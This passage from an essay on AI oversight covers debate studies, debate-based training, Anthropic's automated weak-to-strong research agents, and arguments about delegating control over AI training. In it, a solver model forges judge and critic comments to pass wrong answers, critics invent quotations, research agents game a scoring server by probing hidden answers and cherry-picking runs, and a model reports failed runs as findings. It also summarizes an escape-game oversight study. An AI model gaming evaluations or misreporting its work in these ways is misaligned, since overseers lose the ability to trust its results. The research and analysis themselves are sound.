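Kenton and colleagues describe early studies, from 2022, in which people debated questions about long passages. Debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Later studies got better results when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. But debaters in that position can help just by quoting the passage, so the gains don't show that debate helps a judge who can see everything and still can't tell what is right. In 2024, results were mixed when judges had the same information as the debaters.

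Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win debates, which made an AI judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a single adviser to be more convincing brought no such gain. But the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two advisers who never saw each other's arguments, so most of the benefit seems to come from hearing both sides rather than from the rebuttals.

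In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people in October. The questions concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, a participant might have to decide whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each participant chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

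One of the five groups got a single AI adviser, which argued for one answer, instead of a debate. Another answered a different question on the same topic after the debate. Two more discussed the question after reading the debate, one with other people and one with two AI models. In the table, "after" means after the debate or advice but before any discussion.

| Group | Right before | Right after | p-value |
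|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

The p-values are corrected for the number of tests, and only the second row is significant by the usual standard. The headline rise from 41.3% to 57.6% therefore comes from one group, not all 507 people. The percentages fit a group of 92, with 38 right before the debate and 53 afterwards.

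That group also started about ten points lower than the others. People who are guessing will drift back towards 50% if they guess again, so some of the rise may not come from the debate. The two discussion groups are a useful check because they went through the same steps up to that point. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, compared with 16 in the headline group. The average rise across all three groups, about 10 points, is probably a better estimate of what the debates did. That would still be a useful gain, but it leaves people right less than 60% of the time on questions where guessing gets 50%.

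Carro and colleagues also say the benefit transfers to related questions, but the evidence for this is weak. The rise from 50.6% to 58.4% has a p-value of 1.0, and the 95% confidence interval for the final figure runs from 49% to 67%, which includes chance. They point out that the group ended up about as accurate as people who answered the original question. But the interval for the difference between those two groups runs from −15 to +13 points, so the benefit could have transferred completely or not at all.

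Some other results may be more useful in practice. Answers given with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of answers met that threshold. Combining individual answers into group votes weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate added almost nothing.

### When AI models are the judges

AI judges in the same study had mixed results. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and three other commercial models barely changed. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed the commercial models to hold true or false beliefs, debate significantly helped two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

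The title's contrast between people and AI models is therefore too simple. The commercial models had probably already learned many of the facts, so they had less room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate and the people became more accurate, but the model was still right much more often. The study does show that adding a debate can make an AI judge less accurate, which matters if a developer plans to use its verdicts as training scores.

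Panels of AI judges didn't reliably fix this. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer during discussion (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). In panels of different models, a minority judge was less likely to give up a right answer (11.1%) than a wrong one (27.8%). The judges in the mixed panels also had different simulated personalities, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result fits Kohli's finding that judges with overlapping mistakes add few independent votes.

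Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at when debate helps an AI judge. They tested debate as a way to produce training scores, though they didn't train a model on the results. A solver wrote an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge, which could see the whole task, then decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer and there was no critic.

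The table shows the change in macro-F1, the measure of judging accuracy described earlier. The last column shows how often the judge worked something out for itself in reaching the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 or 14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
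| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | None | 67%, 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | None | 82%, 31% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100%, 100% |

The first row has two figures because the gain depended on the wording of the judge's instructions.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings, and neither held in the other two. In the gpt-oss pairing, the judge began to summarize the arguments instead of testing them, seemingly because a critic was present. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and an AI model reviewed the judges' behaviour. But a developer could test for both conditions on a small set of tasks with known answers before relying on debate.

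Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. These approvals fell by 7 to 10 points in the successful pairings, while rejections of right answers hardly changed. For training, approving fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to repeat it.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Verdicts based on the solver's answer and a single critique matched those from full debates 94 to 99% of the time, and on the code tasks they cost about 2 cents each instead of 6. For scoring answers with a known solution, debate may therefore be little more than an expensive way to get a critique. Critics were also less trustworthy on code, where they objected to correct answers in 3 to 11% of cases, compared with under 2% for logic puzzles. This is probably because a false account of what a program does can sound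 convincing to a judge that can't run it.

### Looking for the disagreement together

Debaters get no credit for admitting that the other side has a point. In July 2026, Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested an alternative based on human mediation in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two expert models give different answers, then try to find the *crux*, the premise or step that causes their disagreement. In each of up to five turns, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. If two models disagreed about the congestion charge, they might find that one predicts drivers will take the bus and the other predicts they will drive around the centre. The council could then check what drivers did in other cities.

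The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two experts disagreed and one was right. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. The table gives the percentage of questions the judges answered correctly.

| What the judge had | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
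| Two separate expert arguments | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Joint search for the crux | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| For comparison, the better expert alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Joint discussion clearly beat debate on average, but the advantage came mostly from one pair of experts. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the judge did better after reading two separate arguments. A judge who knew which expert in that pair was stronger could have done even better by simply accepting its answers. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, joint discussion beat the stronger expert, but only by about 3 points.

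The judge also rarely overruled the experts. The two experts agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and when they did, the judge accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. If both experts settled on the wrong answer, the judge almost never noticed. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap, and they assume that the experts are honest. That assumption would be riskier in training. If a developer rewarded both expert models whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, the models could earn the reward by agreeing quickly, whether or not they were right.

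With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, joint discussion did about 6 points better than debate with the weakest judges but about 3 points worse with stronger ones. A judge apparently needs some ability of its own to benefit from a debate between experts.

### When the gap widens

A method that works when the judge is slightly weaker than the model might fail when the judge is much weaker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly this happens. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If an overseer has a rating of $E_G$ and the model it oversees has a rating of $E_H$, the overseer's chance of winning is

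$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against one another. In one, a model hid a flaw in a program and an overseer looked for it. In another, a simulated AI tried to escape from a company while a monitor tried to stop it. The other two were the party game Mafia, in which villagers look for a hidden killer, and debate, in which the judge was the overseer. The researchers measured how skill at each game rises with a model's general rating, then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer's general rating were 400 points lower than that of the model it oversees.

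The estimated success rates were 9.4% for the escape game, 10.0% for hidden flaws, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for debate. At this gap, the debate judge did barely better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's higher rate is misleading. All four rates fell further for stronger systems.

One result favours debate. More capable models were better at judging debates but no better at winning them. In the hidden-flaw game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, though this was because stronger models more often wrote a flaw that worked, not because they hid it better.

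A developer might cross a large gap in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Engels and colleagues call this *nested oversight*. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and stages help only when the task already favours the overseer. If overseeing and evading are equally hard, a single step across 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, while two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or 6% together. If overseeing is easier, giving the overseer a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, while two steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together.

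These numbers shouldn't be read as forecasts, because the games are simple, the researchers told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and the calculation treats the stages as independent. The stages may not be independent, since a model whose flaw goes unnoticed becomes the next overseer and could pass the flaw on.

### Training a model on debates

None of the 2026 experiments described so far used debate to train a model, so they can't show whether a judge remains reliable while a model is learning to exploit it. Kenton and colleagues tested this in August. They trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress.

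One model played both solver and critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. In the comparison runs, there was no critic, and the solver just tried to convince the judge.

The researchers tracked reward hacking by how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

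$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge approves, and $TN$ and $FN$ are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 63 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. The solver's average reward is 0.69, and the judge's MCC is also 0.69. If the solver then learns to be more convincing without getting more answers right, the judge might approve 69 of the right solutions and 25 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises to 0.94, but the MCC falls to 0.29.

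Without a critic, rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to write comments as if they came from the judge or from a nonexistent critic. Less than a third of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions. In one, the solver gave 128 as the answer to a counting puzzle whose correct answer is 704. It added that "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob was the researchers' name for the critic) and declared an "Easy win", and the judge approved the solution.

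With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver kept most of what it had learned. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so the critic closed 45% of the gap. The improvement in the peak is small, and it is based on four runs with a critic, three without and one with correct answers. Avoiding the later decline may matter more, because a developer with no answer key wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and so couldn't stop training at the right moment.

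In early debate runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A similar study by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, found that debate training raised accuracy, but the critic also learned to win with false objections.

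Training didn't make the critic honest, either. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the solver losing, and by late in training it rarely conceded. When they weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic made up quotations and wrote in capital letters. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable. Rebuttals may therefore help more in training than Elasky and colleagues' tests suggest, at least with a weak judge.

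This is the strongest evidence so far that debate can improve training, but it comes from an experiment on mathematics, not from the training of a released model. No developer appears to have published evidence that critiques, decomposition, debate or weak-to-strong training let people supervise a frontier model on work they couldn't otherwise judge. Some developers may use these methods privately, particularly critiques, which are inexpensive and easy to add. Showing that the methods work would be harder, because questions such as whether a city should charge its drivers have no answer key like the one Kenton and colleagues used to confirm that debate had helped.

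## AI systems that research their own training

Researchers can test weak-to-strong training on questions that have an answer key, which makes a new method easy to score. In April 2026 Anthropic used this to find out whether AI agents could do the research themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* how nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days.

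### A research problem with a score

The strong model, or student, had 4 billion parameters. It had to learn to pick the better of two chatbot responses, using the often mistaken labels of a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters. The researchers scored each method by performance gap recovered (PGR), the share it closed of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and that of a student trained on the correct answers. If those accuracies were 60% and 80%, a PGR of 0.23 would mean that the student was right 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

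Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing, or roughly $22 an hour.

Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it could write code and train models. It devised a method, trained the student with it, and sent the student's predictions to a separate server, which held the correct answers and returned a PGR. The agents could submit any number of predictions. They posted their findings on a shared forum and uploaded their code for the others to reuse.

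One of their methods estimated how far to trust each of the teacher's labels. Take the bookkeeper who marks legal memos as sound or unsound, and suppose the strong model thinks a certain memo has a 70% chance of being sound, but the bookkeeper marked it unsound. If the bookkeeper is right about 90% of such memos, then

$$P(\text{sound}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 21\%$$

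and the method mostly accepts the bookkeeper's verdict. If the bookkeeper is right about only 60% of them, the same calculation gives 61%, and the method leans towards "sound". The student trains on these corrected labels, and the method then uses the student's predictions to estimate the teacher's reliability again. This reached a PGR of 0.78. A stranger method, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the way the student already grouped them internally.

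The people and the agents didn't compete on equal terms. The people were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the code for the known ones. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. Even so, more hours of tuning probably wouldn't have raised the known methods from 0.23 to close to 0.97.

### Whether the methods work elsewhere

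The agents could check their progress against the test questions without limit, so 0.97 probably overstates how good their best method is. Results on new kinds of data are better evidence. The researchers applied two of the methods to judging mathematics answers and computer code, adjusting only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human result. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That method relied heavily on the student's own initial guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

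The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The test was narrower than The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* suggests in reporting that the results vanished in production. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective one, but the full write-up identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 apparently never had a production test. The label-correcting method also needs useful judgments from the strong model itself, and the researchers tried only one simple way of getting them, which was to make the model choose A or B without reasoning first.

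Nobody has shown that the agents' methods improve a released model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues think the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they work with, and recommend giving future agents several datasets at once.

### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so the student could ignore its teacher. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, and sorted them by the AI model that seemed to have written them, since some models made more mistakes than others. Agents also worked out some of the hidden answers by changing their predictions and watching the score.

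Another trick was to train the student many times with different random starting conditions and keep the best result. If identical methods produce PGRs that vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 100 runs will score about 0.075 above the average by chance. In an extreme case, an agent used its luckiest student to train the next one, and repeated the process.

The researchers did not predict any of this, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully and still cheated. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries. The researchers had chosen the chat data for the main experiment partly because it was harder to exploit.

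Some of the shortcuts also passed a standard check, in which researchers test a method on data that differs somewhat from the training data and expect shortcuts to fail. On mathematics and code, the shortcuts kept working because the harder test questions had the same patterns. Someone had to look at how a method worked to see that it wasn't weak-to-strong training.

### What people contributed

The agents designed every experiment, but people did several other things:

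- They chose a problem in which a program could measure success. Anthropic acknowledges that most alignment problems aren't like this.
- They chose the metric, the two models and the datasets, and removed some obvious shortcuts from the data.
- They gave each agent a different starting direction, such as examining the student's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight.
- They tested the methods on other data and on a production model.
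- They inspected the methods and threw out the ones that cheated.

The starting directions took little effort but made a large difference. Without them, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and reached a PGR almost triple the human result, which puts it under 0.7. The directions worked best when they were vague. In smaller trials, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could not run a quick experiment first to see whether an idea was worth pursuing.

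Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on the company's use of AI in its own research, concludes from this experiment that "Direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played." That conclusion leaves out the human inspection of the methods. Without it, a student that always picked the most common answer would have counted as a breakthrough in supervising stronger AI systems.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude instead that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 60 spent on ideas and experiments and 40 on designing the evaluation and checking the results. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project takes 46 hours, and 40 of those (87%) are evaluation. The whole project is only about 2.2 times faster, and even if the first part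 took no time at all, it would be only 2.5 times faster.

The experiment is good evidence for this where a reliable score is possible. The researchers say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. Making many quick attempts may also compensate for a lack of *research taste*, the sense of which ideas are likely to work, but only if something can quickly tell the good ideas from the bad ones. Without a score, supervisors would have to read every idea an agent produces.

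### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its ordinary research AI does. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Led" refers to the level just below full autonomy, where the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

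To make the estimate, Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge then assigned a level on the scale.

Claude was therefore rating its own part in the work. Written records may also exaggerate that part, since an agent logs everything it does, while a researcher can drop a bad idea without writing anything down. Claude's share of the work may differ from its share of the progress, because it could lead hundreds of routine experiments while people choose the few directions that matter. The rise from under 1% to 26% is more convincing than either figure alone, because it is too large for most of these problems to explain, as long as Anthropic measured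 both months the same way.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the trend, in which Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation relies on one company's ratings over a short period, and the easiest work was probably automated first.

Some outside evidence suggests that AI is speeding up the work. A team from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary of the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending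 on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

People directly inspect little of what the agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agent activity each week for further checks and passes about 50 of the most serious to people. This review can catch serious misconduct that the software detects, but it can't replace examining how each promising method worked, as the researchers did in April.

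### Research without a scoring server

Epoch AI tested models on work that has no simple score. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they would apply to an employee. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

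Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it, so the 65% figure doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of Epoch's work. They add that the models may have met the easier criteria. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

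In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their response length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, instead of asking why so many runs were blank, as a careful researcher would have.

Newer models did better, but in November Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models met the contractor standard when analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

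Unlike the agents in Epoch's test, those in Anthropic's April experiment kept trying new methods for days and dropped the ones that failed. The newer models in Epoch's test are generally more capable than Opus 4.6, so a lack of ability probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The scoring server probably accounts for much of it, because it showed an agent that its first attempt scored 0.3 and that another agent had reached 0.6. An agent that has to judge its own work, and prefers it to something better, has no such reason to keep going.

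Epoch's results are also compatible with Claude leading 26% of Anthropic's research, because Anthropic's definition allows for a supervisor, who could fix the remaining 18% of what Epoch's graders wanted. Epoch asked whether a model could hand in finished work that needed no fixing. Much of Anthropic's work is programming, which is easier to check, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Epoch has also tested innovation in AI research more directly, and in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) again answered no, based on early evidence.

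The gap may not last. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If the October and November rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month.

### Automating the evaluations

AI systems already do some of the work of designing and running evaluations. According to *When AI builds itself*, people at Anthropic couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on the company's website. Agents could similarly look for loopholes in a scoring server. The April experiment suggests they'd be good at this, since the agents found several loopholes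 that the researchers had missed. Running a method on new datasets is also routine once someone has chosen the data.

Deciding what to investigate next is harder to automate, and the evidence on it is mixed. Anthropic asked models what they would have done at 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. A Claude judge that could see how the session turned out compared the model's choice with the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. But at another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

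If both rates apply to Mythos Preview, and $x$ is the share of decisions that people get wrong in this way, the model wins half of all comparisons when

$$0.64x + 0.20(1 - x) = 0.5$$

which gives $x \approx 0.68$. The model would be the better guide overall only if researchers went astray in more than about two thirds of their decisions, and that seems unlikely. A model might still be useful for second opinions, particularly if a researcher already suspects that something has gone wrong.

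The April project's one attempt to have Claude supply research ideas in advance also went badly. The ideas clustered around a few directions, and many that sounded sensible didn't work. However, Claude's ideas were specific and the human directions were vague, so the two can't be compared cleanly.

Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong training, with people as the weak teacher, could eventually produce a model that judges research plans well. Agents could then use that model's judgments as their score on problems that no program can check. But nobody can calculate a PGR for research plans without knowing which plans are good. The agents' best method lost half its score when applied to code instead of chat responses, and the researchers know this only because they had correct answers for the code. To test whether a method still works on research plans, they would need at least some plans whose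 quality people had established another way, such as by carrying them out.

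## Who should decide what AI is trained to do

Even if AI agents eventually judge research plans and write training tasks better than any person can, it wouldn't follow that they should choose what the training is for. A surgeon knows more about operations than a patient does, but the patient decides whether to have one. The surgeon's skill is a good reason to take the advice, but it doesn't give the surgeon the right to operate on someone who refuses.

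### Why people might keep the decision

A health insurer might ask an AI developer for a model that finds grounds for rejecting claims, while a patients' group asks the same developer for one that writes appeals against rejections. The developer could build graders for either job from old cases with known outcomes. An AI system that writes excellent tasks could produce 10,000 of either kind, but its skill wouldn't determine which kind it should write. The developer would probably start with the insurer, which can pay more.

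Choosing tasks and standards is therefore partly a choice about whom AI will serve, and people who have to live with the results have some claim to a say in it. Being affected isn't always enough, though. A shop's rivals suffer when it cuts its prices, but few people think they should get a vote. The case for a say is stronger when the effects are serious and hard to avoid, as when an insurer uses a model to deny a patient coverage and the patient can't choose a different model.

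The argument so far doesn't rule out handing the choice to an AI system that people trust, since they could take the choice back if they regretted it. The argument for keeping authority also depends on the premise that taking it back may be hard.

### Why a delegated choice may be hard to take back

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for that premise. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work. The second reason is easier to overlook because the systems have always needed that work. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep their support. That reason weakens if AI systems do the work. The closest existing example is the *rentier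 state*, which gets its income from sources such as oil and can more easily neglect its citizens.

No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that delegates more, so even managers who want people in charge will feel pressure to delegate. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over. Fixing one problem can create another. If a government taxes AI profits and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, they will rely on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly extinction, even if every AI system follows its designer's intentions.

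The same thing could happen on a smaller scale inside a company. Suppose a developer lets an AI system choose its training tasks for three years. The managers would still have the authority to change course, and could halt the training and go back to an older model in an afternoon, but they would have lost much of their ability to use that authority. The employees who used to weigh possible aims may have left, and customers will have built their businesses around the current model. The managers might well ask the same AI system whether to change course.

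*Gradual Disempowerment* reasons from incentives and historical comparisons, and its later steps are much less certain than its early ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. People have also reversed large transfers of control, as when governments renationalised railways. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that every past system still needed human workers, who could refuse to cooperate. The argument about training needs only the modest claim that authority is easier to give away than to recover, not the extreme ending. That claim is plausible for any organization that stops practising a skill.

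### The case for delegating

People can delegate decisions and still keep their aims. Many governments set an inflation target and leave interest rates to a central bank, partly because politicians facing an election might be tempted to set rates too low. People could similarly state their principles once and let AI systems turn them into tasks and scores, as *Constitutional AI* did for judging harms. A capable model might apply those principles more consistently than thousands of contractors working under time limits.

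Human review also takes time, and delay can do harm. If a new medical model would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, delaying it 60 days for review would lead to about 160 more deaths. The review is worth it only if it prevents more harm than that.

If one developer waits for people to approve its aims and a rival doesn't, customers may move to the rival, and the first developer's careful standards will then apply to fewer and fewer users. Kulveit and colleagues treat this pressure as a reason to worry about delegation, but it is equally a reason to doubt that one company can achieve much by refusing to delegate.

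The hardest objection to answer is that "human control" may mean control by a few companies. Executives choose what their models learn, and the contractors who supply the judgments have no say. A patient whose claim is rejected by a model is not comforted to know that a human executive, rather than a machine, chose to train it. An AI system that faithfully applied principles the public had agreed on might treat the patient better.

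The comparison with central banks supports delegation only if similar safeguards exist. Legislatures can read a bank's published decisions, change its target and replace its governors. Stating principles only once would remove those safeguards. Principles also need revision because nobody foresees every case. The accountant who wrote the double-payment task didn't think of refunds until a colleague got a different answer.

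The cost of review is less of a problem than it looks, because keeping authority over training doesn't require reading every task. Suppose 1% of a developer's tasks teach a model something the developer would reject, such as hiding fees from customers. The chance that a random sample of 300 tasks contains at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

A sample of 300 tasks takes 50 hours to read at ten minutes per task, whether the full set contains 100,000 tasks or ten million. But sampling only works if the reviewer can recognise a bad task by reading it. Every task in the sample might also be acceptable when the overall mix is not, for example if thousands of tasks help insurers and none help patients. To catch that, someone would also have to count how many tasks of each kind the full set contains.

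Competition is a reason to make the same rules for every developer, which is easier within one country than between countries. A few companies do control what AI is trained to do, as the objection says, but delegating to AI wouldn't change that. Each company would still choose which model interprets the principles, and could replace that model if it disliked the interpretations. Giving other people a say would address the problem more directly, and AI companies have tried this on a small scale.

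### Asking the public for principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI, which asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and suggest their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, so the average participant voted on only a few dozen statements. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a list of principles. They trained one small model on that list and another on Anthropic's own principles.

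The two lists overlapped by about half. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found them similarly helpful and harmless, but the model that used the public's principles showed less social bias. This is decent evidence that ordinary people can write usable principles without making a model worse, at least for a small chatbot.

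But the organizers kept a lot of authority. They chose the participants, removed some statements, merged similar ones and reworded them for training. They also left out statements that divided the participants, including some about whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. A method like this finds principles people already share, but someone else still has to settle the questions they disagree on, and those may matter more.

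The exercise had little effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it reported adding one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. OpenAI ran its own exercise in 2025, comparing its rules for model behaviour with the views of about 1,000 people from several countries. It adopted some changes based on their answers and declined others. Both companies treated the public's views as advice and made the final decisions themselves.

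Neither company asked participants which tasks its models should learn to do. Participants could say that a chatbot should be impartial, but not whether its developer should train it on tasks that help insurers or tasks that help patients. Consulting people about this would be harder, because developers keep their training priorities secret and few people know what the options are.

### Scoring people and AI together

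Developers also influence what AI becomes good at through the tests they try to do well on. Most tests compare an AI system working alone with a person working alone. In a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues argue that these comparisons steer development towards replacing people, and propose scoring teams of people and AI systems instead.

One proposal is to start with programming. Researchers would assign real bug reports to a person alone, an AI system alone, or a person and an AI system working either together in real time or in turns. They would measure how many bugs each arrangement fixed and how quickly. They would also check whether people accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones, and whether working with AI left people better or worse at fixing bugs without it.

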